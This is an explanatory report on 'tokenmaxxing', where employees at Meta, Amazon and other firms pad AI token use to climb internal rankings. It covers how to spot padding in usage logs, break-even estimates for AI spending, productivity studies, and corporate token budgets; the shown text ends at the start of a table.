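When token use isn't rewarded, the token count is a rough guide to who is using AI for real work, because people mostly start an agent when they have a task for it. A reward also gives them a reason to run agents just to raise the count. The count then includes both useful work and padding, and an outsider can't tell how much of each. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to these rankings: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

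Token counts are especially vulnerable because they measure what goes into the work. Suppose two engineers fix the same bug. One tells the agent which file to look in and uses 2 million tokens, while the other lets it search the whole codebase and uses 10 million. The ranking puts the second engineer far ahead for the same result. The first can catch up by leaving an agent to reread files overnight, which takes a minute to set up and costs the engineer nothing.

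Gergely compares this with the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines they wrote, which rewarded long-winded code.

A ranking also affects people who have no hope of reaching the top. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that he padded his token count only to avoid looking like he used too little AI. He asked the model questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking them up, and had it prototype features he never meant to build. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed each engineer a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on the coding tool Cursor. Staff could look up one another's spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If enough people do that, the average rises and they have to spend more to stay above it.

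Companies had some reason to accept this risk. Rob May, who runs a firm that helps companies use AI more efficiently, told Tan that chief executives had no measure of their employees' skill with AI, so they looked at who used the most tokens. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a research program on software teams, argues that a ranking can get hesitant developers to try new tools, and that a team can't benefit from tools nobody uses. Token counts are reasonable evidence that people have started using AI, but they become misleading when managers use them to judge performance.

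### Signs of padding in usage logs

The methods employees have described should leave traces in the logs, but each trace can also have an innocent cause.

| What the log shows | Possible padding | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs for hours without changing a file or returning a result | An idle agent left on to raise the count | A long test or a monitoring job |
| The same prompt runs repeatedly with no change in between | Repeated runs for their own sake | An unreliable test, or a comparison of models |
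| Nobody merges, opens or cites the output | Throwaway prototypes, meaningless code changes | An honest experiment that failed |
| Many users' spending falls just above a minimum or the team average | People aiming at the number | A shared tool with a fixed daily cost |
| Use jumps the week a ranking appears | Competition | A new model or tool released that week |

High use alone isn't on the list. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing is the new lines of code* gives figures from Jellyfish, which analyzes software teams' work. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review), while developers in the top tenth used about 69 million. The heavy users had about twice the throughput. If that means twice as many pull requests, they used around 20 times as many tokens in total. Some of that may be waste, but they may also have taken on harder problems,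 and the ratio doesn't show which.

Somebody therefore has to look at the work. Shopify, the e-commerce company, had a token ranking in 2025, before Meta's became known, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, checked what the heaviest users were doing. He told Gergely that the company later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also suspended people's access when their spending spiked within a day, until they confirmed that the use was deliberate. Shopify found runaway agents and bugs in its own systems this way, so some of the excess came from malfunctions rather than useful work or padding.

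Thawar also learned more from looking at which developers had the highest cost per token than at which spent the most overall. The developers with expensive tokens were doing in-depth work. Caching may partly explain this, since an agent that keeps rereading the same files uses mostly cheap cached tokens. Very high token use at a very low average price is therefore worth checking, although an efficient agent on a long, useful task can produce the same pattern.

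### The case for heavy use

Some executives defended very high spending as good value. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Days earlier, he had said that tokens worth half an engineer's base pay could amplify their work tenfold. Munis notes that he didn't explain why it should be half. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, so it profits when companies use more tokens.

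Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. "It's like, this is easy money," he told Forbes, as Roytburg reports. "Keep doing it. No limit."

The arithmetic is sound if the productivity figure is right. Spending a full salary on tokens doubles the cost of the engineer, so output only has to double to break even. At five times the output, each unit of work costs 40% of what it did before, and at ten times it costs 20%. But Bosworth didn't say how he measured the gain, and he was describing his best engineer. Someone that good may choose tasks and check results better than most colleagues can, so the same budget could increase an average engineer's output much less.

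In an April memo quoted by The Decoder, Bosworth told staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". This is consistent with his praise of the engineer, whom he valued for his output. But an employee who had heard Bosworth say "no limit", and whose review asked for evidence of AI-driven work, could easily have concluded that it was better to use more tokens.

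Meta took until September to put the memo's principle into its review rules. On 1 September two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to evaluate impact, according to 龙. Managers were to consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. By then agents assisted with 93% of Meta's code changes, so the company had little to gain by pushing adoption further.

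### Amazon's ranking

Amazon had a similar ranking, KiroRank, named after its AI coding tool, Kiro. A group of employees built it, and it gave heavy users badges for their internal profiles, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that staff had agents do unnecessary tasks to move up the ranking. Amazon also had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

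Unlike Meta, Amazon had told employees that their token use would not count in performance reviews. Roytburg writes that several employees told the Financial Times they suspected managers were watching it anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, some employees admit to gaming the ranking, including one who did so after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon's experience suggests that employees may inflate their token use even without a formal reward, as long as they can see the numbers and believe that their managers care about those numbers.

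Amazon closed KiroRank in late May 2026. The company said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. According to heise, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the ranking had begun with good intentions but that inflated use had cost the company money. Amazon said KiroRank had never been an official tool. It now tracks how regularly developers use AI to ship useful code.

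### Did incentives cause the overruns?

Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis blame the widely reported cases at Meta, Uber and elsewhere on poor incentives and lax oversight, not on a lack of worthwhile projects to spend tokens on. They say they didn't find the same incentives at the other organizations they spoke to.

The evidence from Meta and Amazon supports the first part of this. Employees at both companies described padding and linked it to rankings or pressure from managers. Meta also had weak oversight. The Decoder reports that the company admitted in a June memo that individuals and teams could neither see nor control their own consumption. Shopify's experience also fits, since the company celebrated heavy users but checked what they were doing.

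The claim fits Uber less well. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, but that could result from useful work and a bad forecast as easily as from padding. It is also unclear whether the worthwhile projects existed. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said the company could not yet directly link its token spending to useful features, according to Tan. Huang and colleagues' examples of high returns are employees' estimates of the time they saved. Their firm also sells investors a model that forecasts AI spending, so it has some incentive to describe the waste as a management problem rather than a sign of weak demand.

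Microsoft and Salesforce had similar incentives, and OpenAI has its own ranking. Its top user went through 210 billion tokens in a week, averaging more than three times as many per day as Meta's leading user.

If the ranking had been the main cause of Meta's consumption, use should have fallen after the page went offline on 8 April. Two months later the company was still reporting an exponential increase, so the ranking was probably not the main cause. The growth could still have included plenty of padding, because the review rules remained in place until September. Even after the rules changed, employees told WIRED that their use was still surging. They had begun testing Hatch, a Meta agent that operates a computer and consumes more tokens than older tools.

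Meta's decision to cut back is also weak evidence of waste, because a company may ration something useful when it becomes expensive or scarce. The Financial Times reported in June that Google was limiting the tokens it supplied to Meta, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*.

Incentives and poor oversight therefore explain some of Meta's consumption, but the share could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. The accounts of padding come from a small number of employees, mostly anonymous, none of whom estimated how many tokens it used. Meta could estimate the wasted share from its own logs by drawing 400 sessions at random, with each session's chance of selection proportional to its tokens, and having engineers judge whether each one served a real purpose. The proportion that didn't would estimate the wasted share of all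 tokens to within about five percentage points. At the roughly $60 million list price estimated earlier for the month, every ten percentage points of waste would have cost about $6 million.

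## Judging whether the spending paid for itself

Even tokens spent on useful work can cost more than the work is worth. To find out whether they did, a company has to choose an outcome it cares about and estimate what that outcome would have been with less AI. It then adds up every cost, including the time people spend on review and rework, and works out how much the outcome must improve to cover them. If Meta's bill was $221 million, the average employee's output had to rise by about 10% for the spending to pay for itself. Several studies of programmers have found larger gains, but mostly in the amount of code produced. The studies give much less support to spending as much as Meta's heaviest users did.

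### The break-even point

Spread over 85,000 employees, $221 million is $2,600 each for the month. Suppose an employee costs the company $25,000 a month in pay, benefits and overheads (an assumed figure, not Meta's). If the employee's work is worth that much, output has to rise by $2,600 ÷ $25,000, or about 10%, to cover the tokens.

Tokens are only part of the cost, so the full calculation is

break-even rise in output = (*T* + *R*) ÷ *W*,

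where *T* is the monthly token bill per employee, *R* is the value of the extra time that people spend checking and fixing AI output, and *W* is the monthly value of the employee's work without the tokens.

Companies rarely measure *R*, but it can be large. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked its staff about material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, 55% of the 299 who answered had handled some, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. That is 4% of a 40-hour week, or $1,000 a month for an employee who costs $25,000 a month. Adding this to the $2,600 of tokens raises the break-even point from 10% to 14%.

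The result also depends on *W*. Companies usually hire people whose work they expect to be worth more than their pay, and if the work is worth twice their pay, the required rise halves. But AI may speed up only part of a job. If coding accounts for a third of the value of an engineer's work and nothing else improves, the value of the coding has to rise by about 30% to lift the total by 10%.

The table leaves out review costs and keeps the $25,000 assumption. The lower estimates use Opus 4.6 list prices and the token mix that SyFI measured in real coding sessions.

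| Case | Tokens per month | Required rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Average employee, $221 million total | $2,600 | 10% |
| Average employee, $64 million total | $750 | 3% |
| Top user, 281 billion tokens at $3 per million | $843,000 | 3,370% |
| Top user, SyFI's mix | $243,000 | 970% |

For the spending to pay for itself, Meta's top user would have had to produce nearly 35 times as much as before at $3 per million tokens, or nearly 11 times as much at the lower price. One person could conceivably create that much value, for instance by automating a task that thousands of colleagues do, but nobody has reported what this user's agents produced.

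Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has described a case between these extremes. He said that running AI tools could eventually cost about as much as employing an engineer, according to *Beyond tokenmaxxing* (Kumari, 2026). Output would then have to double for the spending to pay for itself, as with Bosworth's best engineer.

### What the average hides

Few employees have a token bill close to the average. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of the engineers who used coding agents accounted for 79% of the tokens. If Meta's $221 million was split the same way, the heaviest third of employees used about $6,200 of tokens each and had to raise their output by 25% to cover the cost, while the rest used about $820 each and had to raise theirs by only 3%. Meta's use may have been even more concentrated, since many of its 85,000 employees don't write code.

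A company could therefore clear the 10% threshold overall while losing money on a large part of the bill. If light users get most of the benefit from their first few hundred dollars, their gains can offset a great deal of wasted spending by the heaviest users. Alternatively, a few heavy users could produce most of the value while everyone else gets little from the tools.

The average also compares all of the spending with none of it. Managers more often decide whether to allow somewhat more or less, so they need to know what the last dollars bought. An engineer might spend the first $500 of tokens on the tasks where an agent helps most and the next $500 on tasks where it helps little.

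### Choosing an outcome

Researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 markers of productivity, of which a typical study used five. It concludes that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple conclusion that applies regardless of context.

Companies mostly choose from a shorter list, and employees can game every measure on it.

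| Measure | How to raise it without doing better work | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Run agents on pointless tasks | What the agents produced |
| Lines of code | Have the AI write longer code | How much of the code is still there months later |
| Merged changes | Split one change into several, or approve colleagues' changes without reading them | Size of changes, depth of review, later fixes |
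| Launched features | Launch small features that nobody asked for | Whether customers use them |
| Hours saved | Overstate how long the task would have taken | Timings of comparable tasks |

Measures lower in the table aren't always better. A launched feature is closer to what customers pay for than a merged change is, but it may take months to appear and depend on many people's work, which makes it hard to trace back to any one person's token use.

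Uber ran into this problem in May 2026. By then, 95% of its engineers were using AI tools every month and AI was generating 70% of its committed code, according to the Miami Herald. But Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, could not connect such figures to anything customers would notice. "That link is not there yet," he said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026). He said Uber might be shipping more, but it was very hard to show from the usage figures that it was producing, for example, 25% more useful consumer features.

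His remark described a gap in measurement, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that the spending failed. Uber's adoption figures would look the same whether or not the AI-written code had improved the product.

Amazon has since told its engineers that adoption rates, token consumption, code changes and code reviews are "deeply flawed" measures when they are disconnected from results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. The guidance comes from a memo on how AI is changing developers' jobs, which Amazon circulated in September 2026 and published on 27 October. Amazon prefers to judge teams by long-term outcomes, though managers may still look at usage data alongside other evidence. It suggests examining both the teams that use AI most and those that use it least to see whether adoption leads to better delivery. It also doesn't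 consider it a failing when an engineer finds that current tools don't help with a task.

The memo's preference for outcomes leaves open which outcomes to count. Marc Brooker, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, gave CNBC a more specific measure, "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes in production, according to Business Today. This still counts code changes, but only those that reach customers and work. A team could raise its feature velocity by splitting one launch into several, so the measure needs a check on whether the features matter.

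Amazon's suggested comparison also has a weakness. Teams that use a lot of AI may have newer code, easier projects or better engineers, so they might have delivered more than other teams even without AI. Randomized trials are designed to remove such differences.

### Randomized trials

Early trials of AI coding tools mostly found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes two of them. In a controlled experiment, developers with access to GitHub Copilot finished an assigned JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. A larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company found an average productivity gain of 26%, most of it among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had a commercial interest in the result.

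In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed it had made them faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks done with AI took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

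METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also worked on something else while an agent was running, so the time they recorded for each task was hard to interpret. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

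The trials therefore offer little guidance on the agents that drove Meta's bill. They also measured time per task, and none related the gain to the number of tokens used.

### Output and spending inside companies

Studies of company records cover newer tools and many more people, but the engineers in them chose how much AI to use.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. The researchers used the records of engineers who had adopted neither tool to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of the four months. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened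 three months earlier, they found no effect, which suggests that the adopters weren't already merging more than predicted before the rollout.

They also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Some of the difference may be because engineers have more reason to open a coding tool when they have more code to write. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they don't report what the tokens cost.

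*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does include costs. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on tokens. It gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but had no part in the analysis.

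Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 46% increase to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Two stricter methods compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. They estimated average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was 12%, which could also have been due to chance.

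A public target for merged pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller requests. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence that people weren't gaming the target, though it doesn't show that the added code was valuable.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. That is roughly $45 of additional token spending per additional pull request. If a developer costs the assumed $25,000 a month, output has to rise by only 3.4% to cover the $856, and even the lowest estimate of the gain is higher than that.

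Including the cost of review raises the break-even point, because the load on each reviewer doubled. If engineers had been spending a tenth of their time on review and kept to the same standard, the extra reviewing would have cost $2,500 a month per engineer, nearly three times as much as the tokens. The spending would then break even at a gain of 13.4%, just below the lowest estimate.

The company avoided much of that cost by reviewing less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review covered 84% by the end. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues could not rule out defects or maintenance problems that take longer to appear.

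### What more tokens buy

Jellyfish has the largest dataset comparing token use with merged code. Its *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Developers in the lowest usage tier merged about 0.77 pull requests a week at a token cost of $0.28 each, while those in the highest tier merged 2.15 at $89.32 each, WorkOS reports. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits from companies' interest in such comparisons.

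The 300-fold rise in unit cost starts from almost nothing. At $89.32 each, 2.15 pull requests a week cost $192 in tokens, compared with about $5,800 a week for an engineer who costs $25,000 a month. If the tokens caused output to nearly triple, they were a bargain. But the comparison can't show that they did, because it compares different people, and the heaviest users may have been more productive to begin with.

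*The AI Era's Lines of Code* avoids this by following the same 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026, matching their token use to their commits (recorded sets of code changes). In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits, with an interval of 2% to 25%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use involved 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th.

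This result allows a rough estimate of when extra spending stops paying for itself. If doubling an engineer's tokens really causes a 10% rise in commits, and total output rises by the same percentage, doubling adds work worth $2,500 a month at the assumed employee cost. Doubling a monthly token bill of $750 would therefore easily pay for itself, doubling one of $2,600 would roughly break even, and doubling one of $6,200 would lose money. With the interval of 2% to 25% for the rise in commits, the break-even bill could be between $500 and $6,250. Going from Meta's average use to its top user's takes a little over eight doublings. At 10% each, they would slightly more than double that person's output, far short of the 35-fold increase required.

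It is possible that no JetBrains engineer used nearly that much, so the estimate for the top user is an extrapolation. The engineers chose when to use more tokens, and a spending limit or target might have a different effect. The study also leaves out useful work that never becomes a commit. Up to two-fifths of the tokens did not vary with the week's commits, and in a separate survey, technical staff said they also used the agents for data analysis, research and planning. Some of the researchers work for JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, and part of the recorded use may have been tests of its own products.

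The study also shows why cost per merged change is a poor measure of efficiency. In a week with twice the usual commits, engineers used only about 20% more tokens. Tokens per commit therefore fell by about 40%, making engineers look more efficient because they had a busy week. When a new model came out during the study, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits, so a company that tracked this ratio could blame its staff for a change in the model.

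### From more code to finished software

Writing code is one step in producing software, and the gains from AI shrink in later steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of the software for people to use. The drop was even steeper for agents that work alongside the developer, where a 741% increase in lines of code led to only 20% more releases.

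The explanation Demirer and colleagues propose is that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows the consequence:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

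Here *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort that goes into everything after it, and *Y* is finished output. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. All three variables start at 1. If the amount of code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it could rise by only 26%. To increase output much further, the company would have to speed up the human work or automate it too.

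More releases don't guarantee more value either. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them.

The study relies partly on Microsoft's internal usage data, though its three authors work at universities. It leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which makes it an imperfect guide to Meta. But it is a reason for caution about the 24% at Microsoft or the 46% at He's company. If only part of a gain in pull requests reaches customers, pull requests must rise by more than 10% for the spending to break even.

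### Reported time savings

Individual employees often describe much larger benefits. An Amazon recruiter told Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that placing a principal engineer within the company used to take six to nine months, and that AI tools for interview notes and reports had halved that time. Someone at a large data and analytics provider said a week's work now took a few hours.

If such an account is accurate, the savings can easily cover an ordinary token bill. Cutting 40 hours of work to four saves 36 hours, worth about $5,200 for an employee who costs $25,000 a month. Saving that much once a month would cover twice a $2,600 token bill, provided the employee used the time for something equally valuable.

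These accounts can show that AI is useful for particular jobs and help a company decide where to look for returns. They can't establish the average return, because people with a striking success are more likely to mention it. They also don't show what else changed. For example, recruitment might get faster because there are more candidates. Even if it takes half as many months, the hours people spend on it may not fall by half.

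Surveys capture a wider range of people but still rely on their estimates. In 91% of responses to a survey at JetBrains, technical staff said their coding agent had saved them time that week, with a median of 10 hours, or a quarter of a working week. Yet when the survey asked what kind of value the week's work had created, 59% chose experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. METR's first trial also gives reason for caution, because its developers thought AI had saved them time on tasks that had taken longer with it.

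Company-wide claims have similar problems. Before Amazon published its guidance, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its AI assistant had saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years on application upgrades and produced $260 million in annualized efficiency gains, according to Jacobs in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. The $260 million presumably isn't the value of the developers' time, since that would be only about $58,000 per developer-year. The 4,500 figure depends on how long Amazon thinks the upgrades would have taken by hand, and on whether it would have done them all.

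### Meta's own results

Meta does not appear to have published data connecting its token use to launched features, revenue or measured time savings. It has mostly disclosed adoption figures, such as the 93% of code changes that agents assisted with. Bosworth's claim about his best engineer is another anecdote.

Meta could get a better answer by randomly giving some teams larger token budgets than others for a few months and comparing what they launch. Nobody would have to work without AI, the condition that drove developers away from METR's trial. Comparing whole teams would also count the extra review work that one engineer's output creates for colleagues.

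Such a test need not be very large. JetBrains engineers' weekly commits typically differ from their own average by a factor of two. With that much variation, a test with about 140 engineers in each group, tracked for 12 weeks before the change and 12 weeks after, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in commits. It would need more people if it assigned teams instead of individuals or measured launches, which are rarer than commits, but Meta has thousands of engineers.

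## Setting and enforcing a token budget

Companies rarely wait for good evidence of value before they limit AI spending, because bills arrive monthly and a proper trial takes several months. Uber introduced limits after using up its annual budget by April 2026. Meta announced its plans for limits in June. To set a budget, a company has to measure who uses what, decide who holds the money and how much they get, and choose what happens when it runs out.

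### Uber's overrun

In April, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had spent its entire AI budget for 2026 (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). Huang and colleagues write that the money lasted four months, while Gergely says three. Gergely's newsletter came out on 16 April, so the money can't have lasted four full months. If a yearly budget runs out in three months, the company is spending four times as fast as it planned.

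ServiceNow, a business software company, also used up its annual budget for Anthropic's tools in the first few months of the year, according to the story in The Information that Parekh quotes. An annual budget is only a forecast unless someone compares it with actual use during the year. Companies had less need to do that when they paid per seat, because they knew the cost in advance.

Uber responded with a limit of $1,500 a month per employee for each agentic coding tool, so an engineer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month. Huang and colleagues and ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* give the limit as $1,500 per employee, but Uber's spokesperson said it applies to each tool. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) also reports that spending on one tool doesn't reduce the budget for another. The limit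 covers only agentic coding software, although Uber's chief executive has said that the legal and marketing teams are using AI more too.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median Uber engineer's pay. He takes this as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber, but it is better evidence of how much Uber lets an engineer spend without asking permission, since the company grants exceptions and many engineers may never reach the limit.

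### Meta's June memo and the AI Gateway

Meta sent its memo to about 6,000 employees on 9 June 2026, as part of a wider cost-cutting program. In it, Meta forecast spending "billions on internal use alone" for the year. That means at least $2 billion, or more than $2,000 a month per employee, since Meta had fewer than 80,000 employees after its spring layoffs.

The plan began with AI Gateway, an internal dashboard that a team of product developers and engineers had created to show AI use and spending in one place. Meta was also building a way to track each employee's use in real time, set budgets and limit spending, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). It planned to add automated alerts for unusual spikes later. The team was using current costs to forecast future ones, so that Meta could plan its computing capacity and negotiate with suppliers.

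Meta said it would announce the new controls to more staff within weeks. It expected to move in 2027 toward "managing AI tokens in a more structured way", with budgets and decisions about who gets how much. Leaving budgets until later is sensible because a company that doesn't know what each team uses can only guess at what each team needs.

Meta seems to have had some limits in force by December 2026, but the amounts are not public. In October, TechRadar's *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* reported that the company had imposed token limits and spending controls. In early November, Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* reported that Meta had "introduced token budgets". Each article gives the limits one sentence, and neither explains whether the budgets apply to people or teams, or whether access stops when a budget is used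 up. Meta may have started its budgets early, or both articles may be loosely describing the June controls. The full system that Meta planned for 2027 may not have started yet.

Meta also restricts some uses of outside models for reasons other than cost. These restrictions may reduce the token bill, but they aren't a budget. Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that engineers in Meta's applied AI division face strict rules on how they may use Claude Code and Codex. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and these engineers were building Meta's replacement for the outside tools.

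### Metering use by person and project

To meter use, a company can send every AI request through a single gateway. The gateway records each request's user, project, model and number of tokens of each type, then uses the prices to calculate its cost. Providers have their own usage reports, but the usage of someone who works with three tools will be split across three of them. An agent that runs on a schedule needs a named owner so that its cost can be assigned to someone.

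A company can easily leave out the project label, which is hard to add later. Without it, the company can see that an engineer spent $4,000 but not whether the money went on a product launch or an abandoned experiment. Engineers won't label every request by hand, so the gateway has to infer the project from something they already provide, such as the code repository the agent is working in.

Metering use for a month or two before any limits take effect can also correct wrong assumptions about who the heavy users are. The consulting firm Accenture found in its internal data that engineers weren't the main source of its token use. In a leaked recording that Willison quotes from 404 Media, its AI strategy lead said much of it came from other staff, and a colleague added that converting PDFs to plain text was one of the big uses. A limit on coding tools alone, like Uber's, would not have covered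 that use.

A gateway can break the cache without anyone noticing, so a company should compare the cached share of its input before and after installing one.

Companies that don't meter their AI use can get unexpectedly large bills, though the most extreme story is doubtful. People Matters' *Microsoft and Meta push employees towards in-house AI tools over Anthropic's Claude* repeats an Axios report in which a consultant said a client ran up a Claude bill of about $500 million in one month after failing to set proper usage controls. The consultant didn't name the client, and a bill that size would have been a fifth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at its spring rate. Leaked material that 404 Media obtained from half a dozen companies supports a smaller example, in which one company's AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month.

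### Who holds the budget

Uber gives each person a budget. This is the simplest arrangement to enforce, but it treats people alike even when their work differs.

A team budget is more flexible than individual budgets. If ten people share $15,000 a month, one of them can spend $8,000 during a difficult migration while the others spend little. With $1,500 each, that person would have to stop or ask for an exception, even if the team were well under its total. But one runaway agent can use up a shared budget, so the company may still need a high limit on each person.

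Microsoft sets budgets at a higher level, the division. The Indian Express' *Why Microsoft is cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’ despite strong earnings* reports that under internal guidelines from July 2026, every division will have a token budget target, but the guidelines don't give an amount. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) calls these targets caps, but ITPro writes that Microsoft had no formal cap in August. The guidelines themselves use the word "target", and nobody has reported that a division loses access when it exceeds its target.

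At least one Microsoft division also limits individuals. Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, reported in October that the Cloud and AI division had cut most people's monthly caps from $100,000 to about $10,000. The old cap was too high to have stopped many people. About 350 Microsoft employees had reported their own spending by late August, with a median of $300 and a high of $28,000 in 28 days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. These people chose to report and may not be typical, but if the division's staff resemble them, the new cap affects very few people.

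According to Huang and colleagues, a large US airline charges tokens to projects. When a project comes in, the finance team sets aside a percentage of its expected revenue for expenses such as travel and contractors, and tokens now have to come out of the same money. Project managers who spend more on AI have less for contractors, so they have a reason to compare how much each gets done. This method depends on honest revenue forecasts, and it doesn't show how to budget for work that brings in no revenue, such as maintaining old systems.

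Accenture combines a personal allowance with project budgets. Since 1 October 2026 it has paid centrally for $29 of Claude use a month for each employee on its standard plan. Anyone who needs more has to supply the code of a project or team that will pay, according to Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*. This suits a consulting firm, which can charge tokens to a project much as it charges staff time.

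### Choosing the amount

Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ran the widest survey of what companies allow, talking to more than 50 companies by Slack, by phone and at a conference held by Databricks, a data software company. Most of the companies had a hard cap, but the amounts varied widely. A large aerospace and defense manufacturer allowed $250 a month and a pharmaceutical company $500, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. At many of the companies, most employees used far less than their limit.

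Some companies had no limit, either because staff had so little access to AI that cost wasn't a concern or because managers thought the extra output justified the spending. SemiAnalysis itself is in the second group, and a few of its employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day.

The survey is good evidence that many kinds of limits exist, but it doesn't reliably show how common each kind is. The sample isn't random, and people at a data conference are more likely than most to work for companies that use a lot of AI. Many of the companies are anonymous, so nobody can check their figures. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many had hard caps, soft limits or neither. In some cases the researchers spoke to an individual analyst or data scientist, who may not know the company-wide policy. SemiAnalysis also sells a forecast of AI spending, and it concludes from these conversations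 that budgets pose little risk to the AI companies' revenue.

Many other companies spend very little on AI. Newmoney's *Η νέα ιεραρχία των εργαζομένων και η μάχη για τα AI budgets* cites newer Ramp data showing that the median company's AI spending per employee rose from $5 to $15, apparently per month, between September 2025 and September 2026.

| Company | Date | Limit | Applies to | If someone needs more |
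|---|---|---|---|---|
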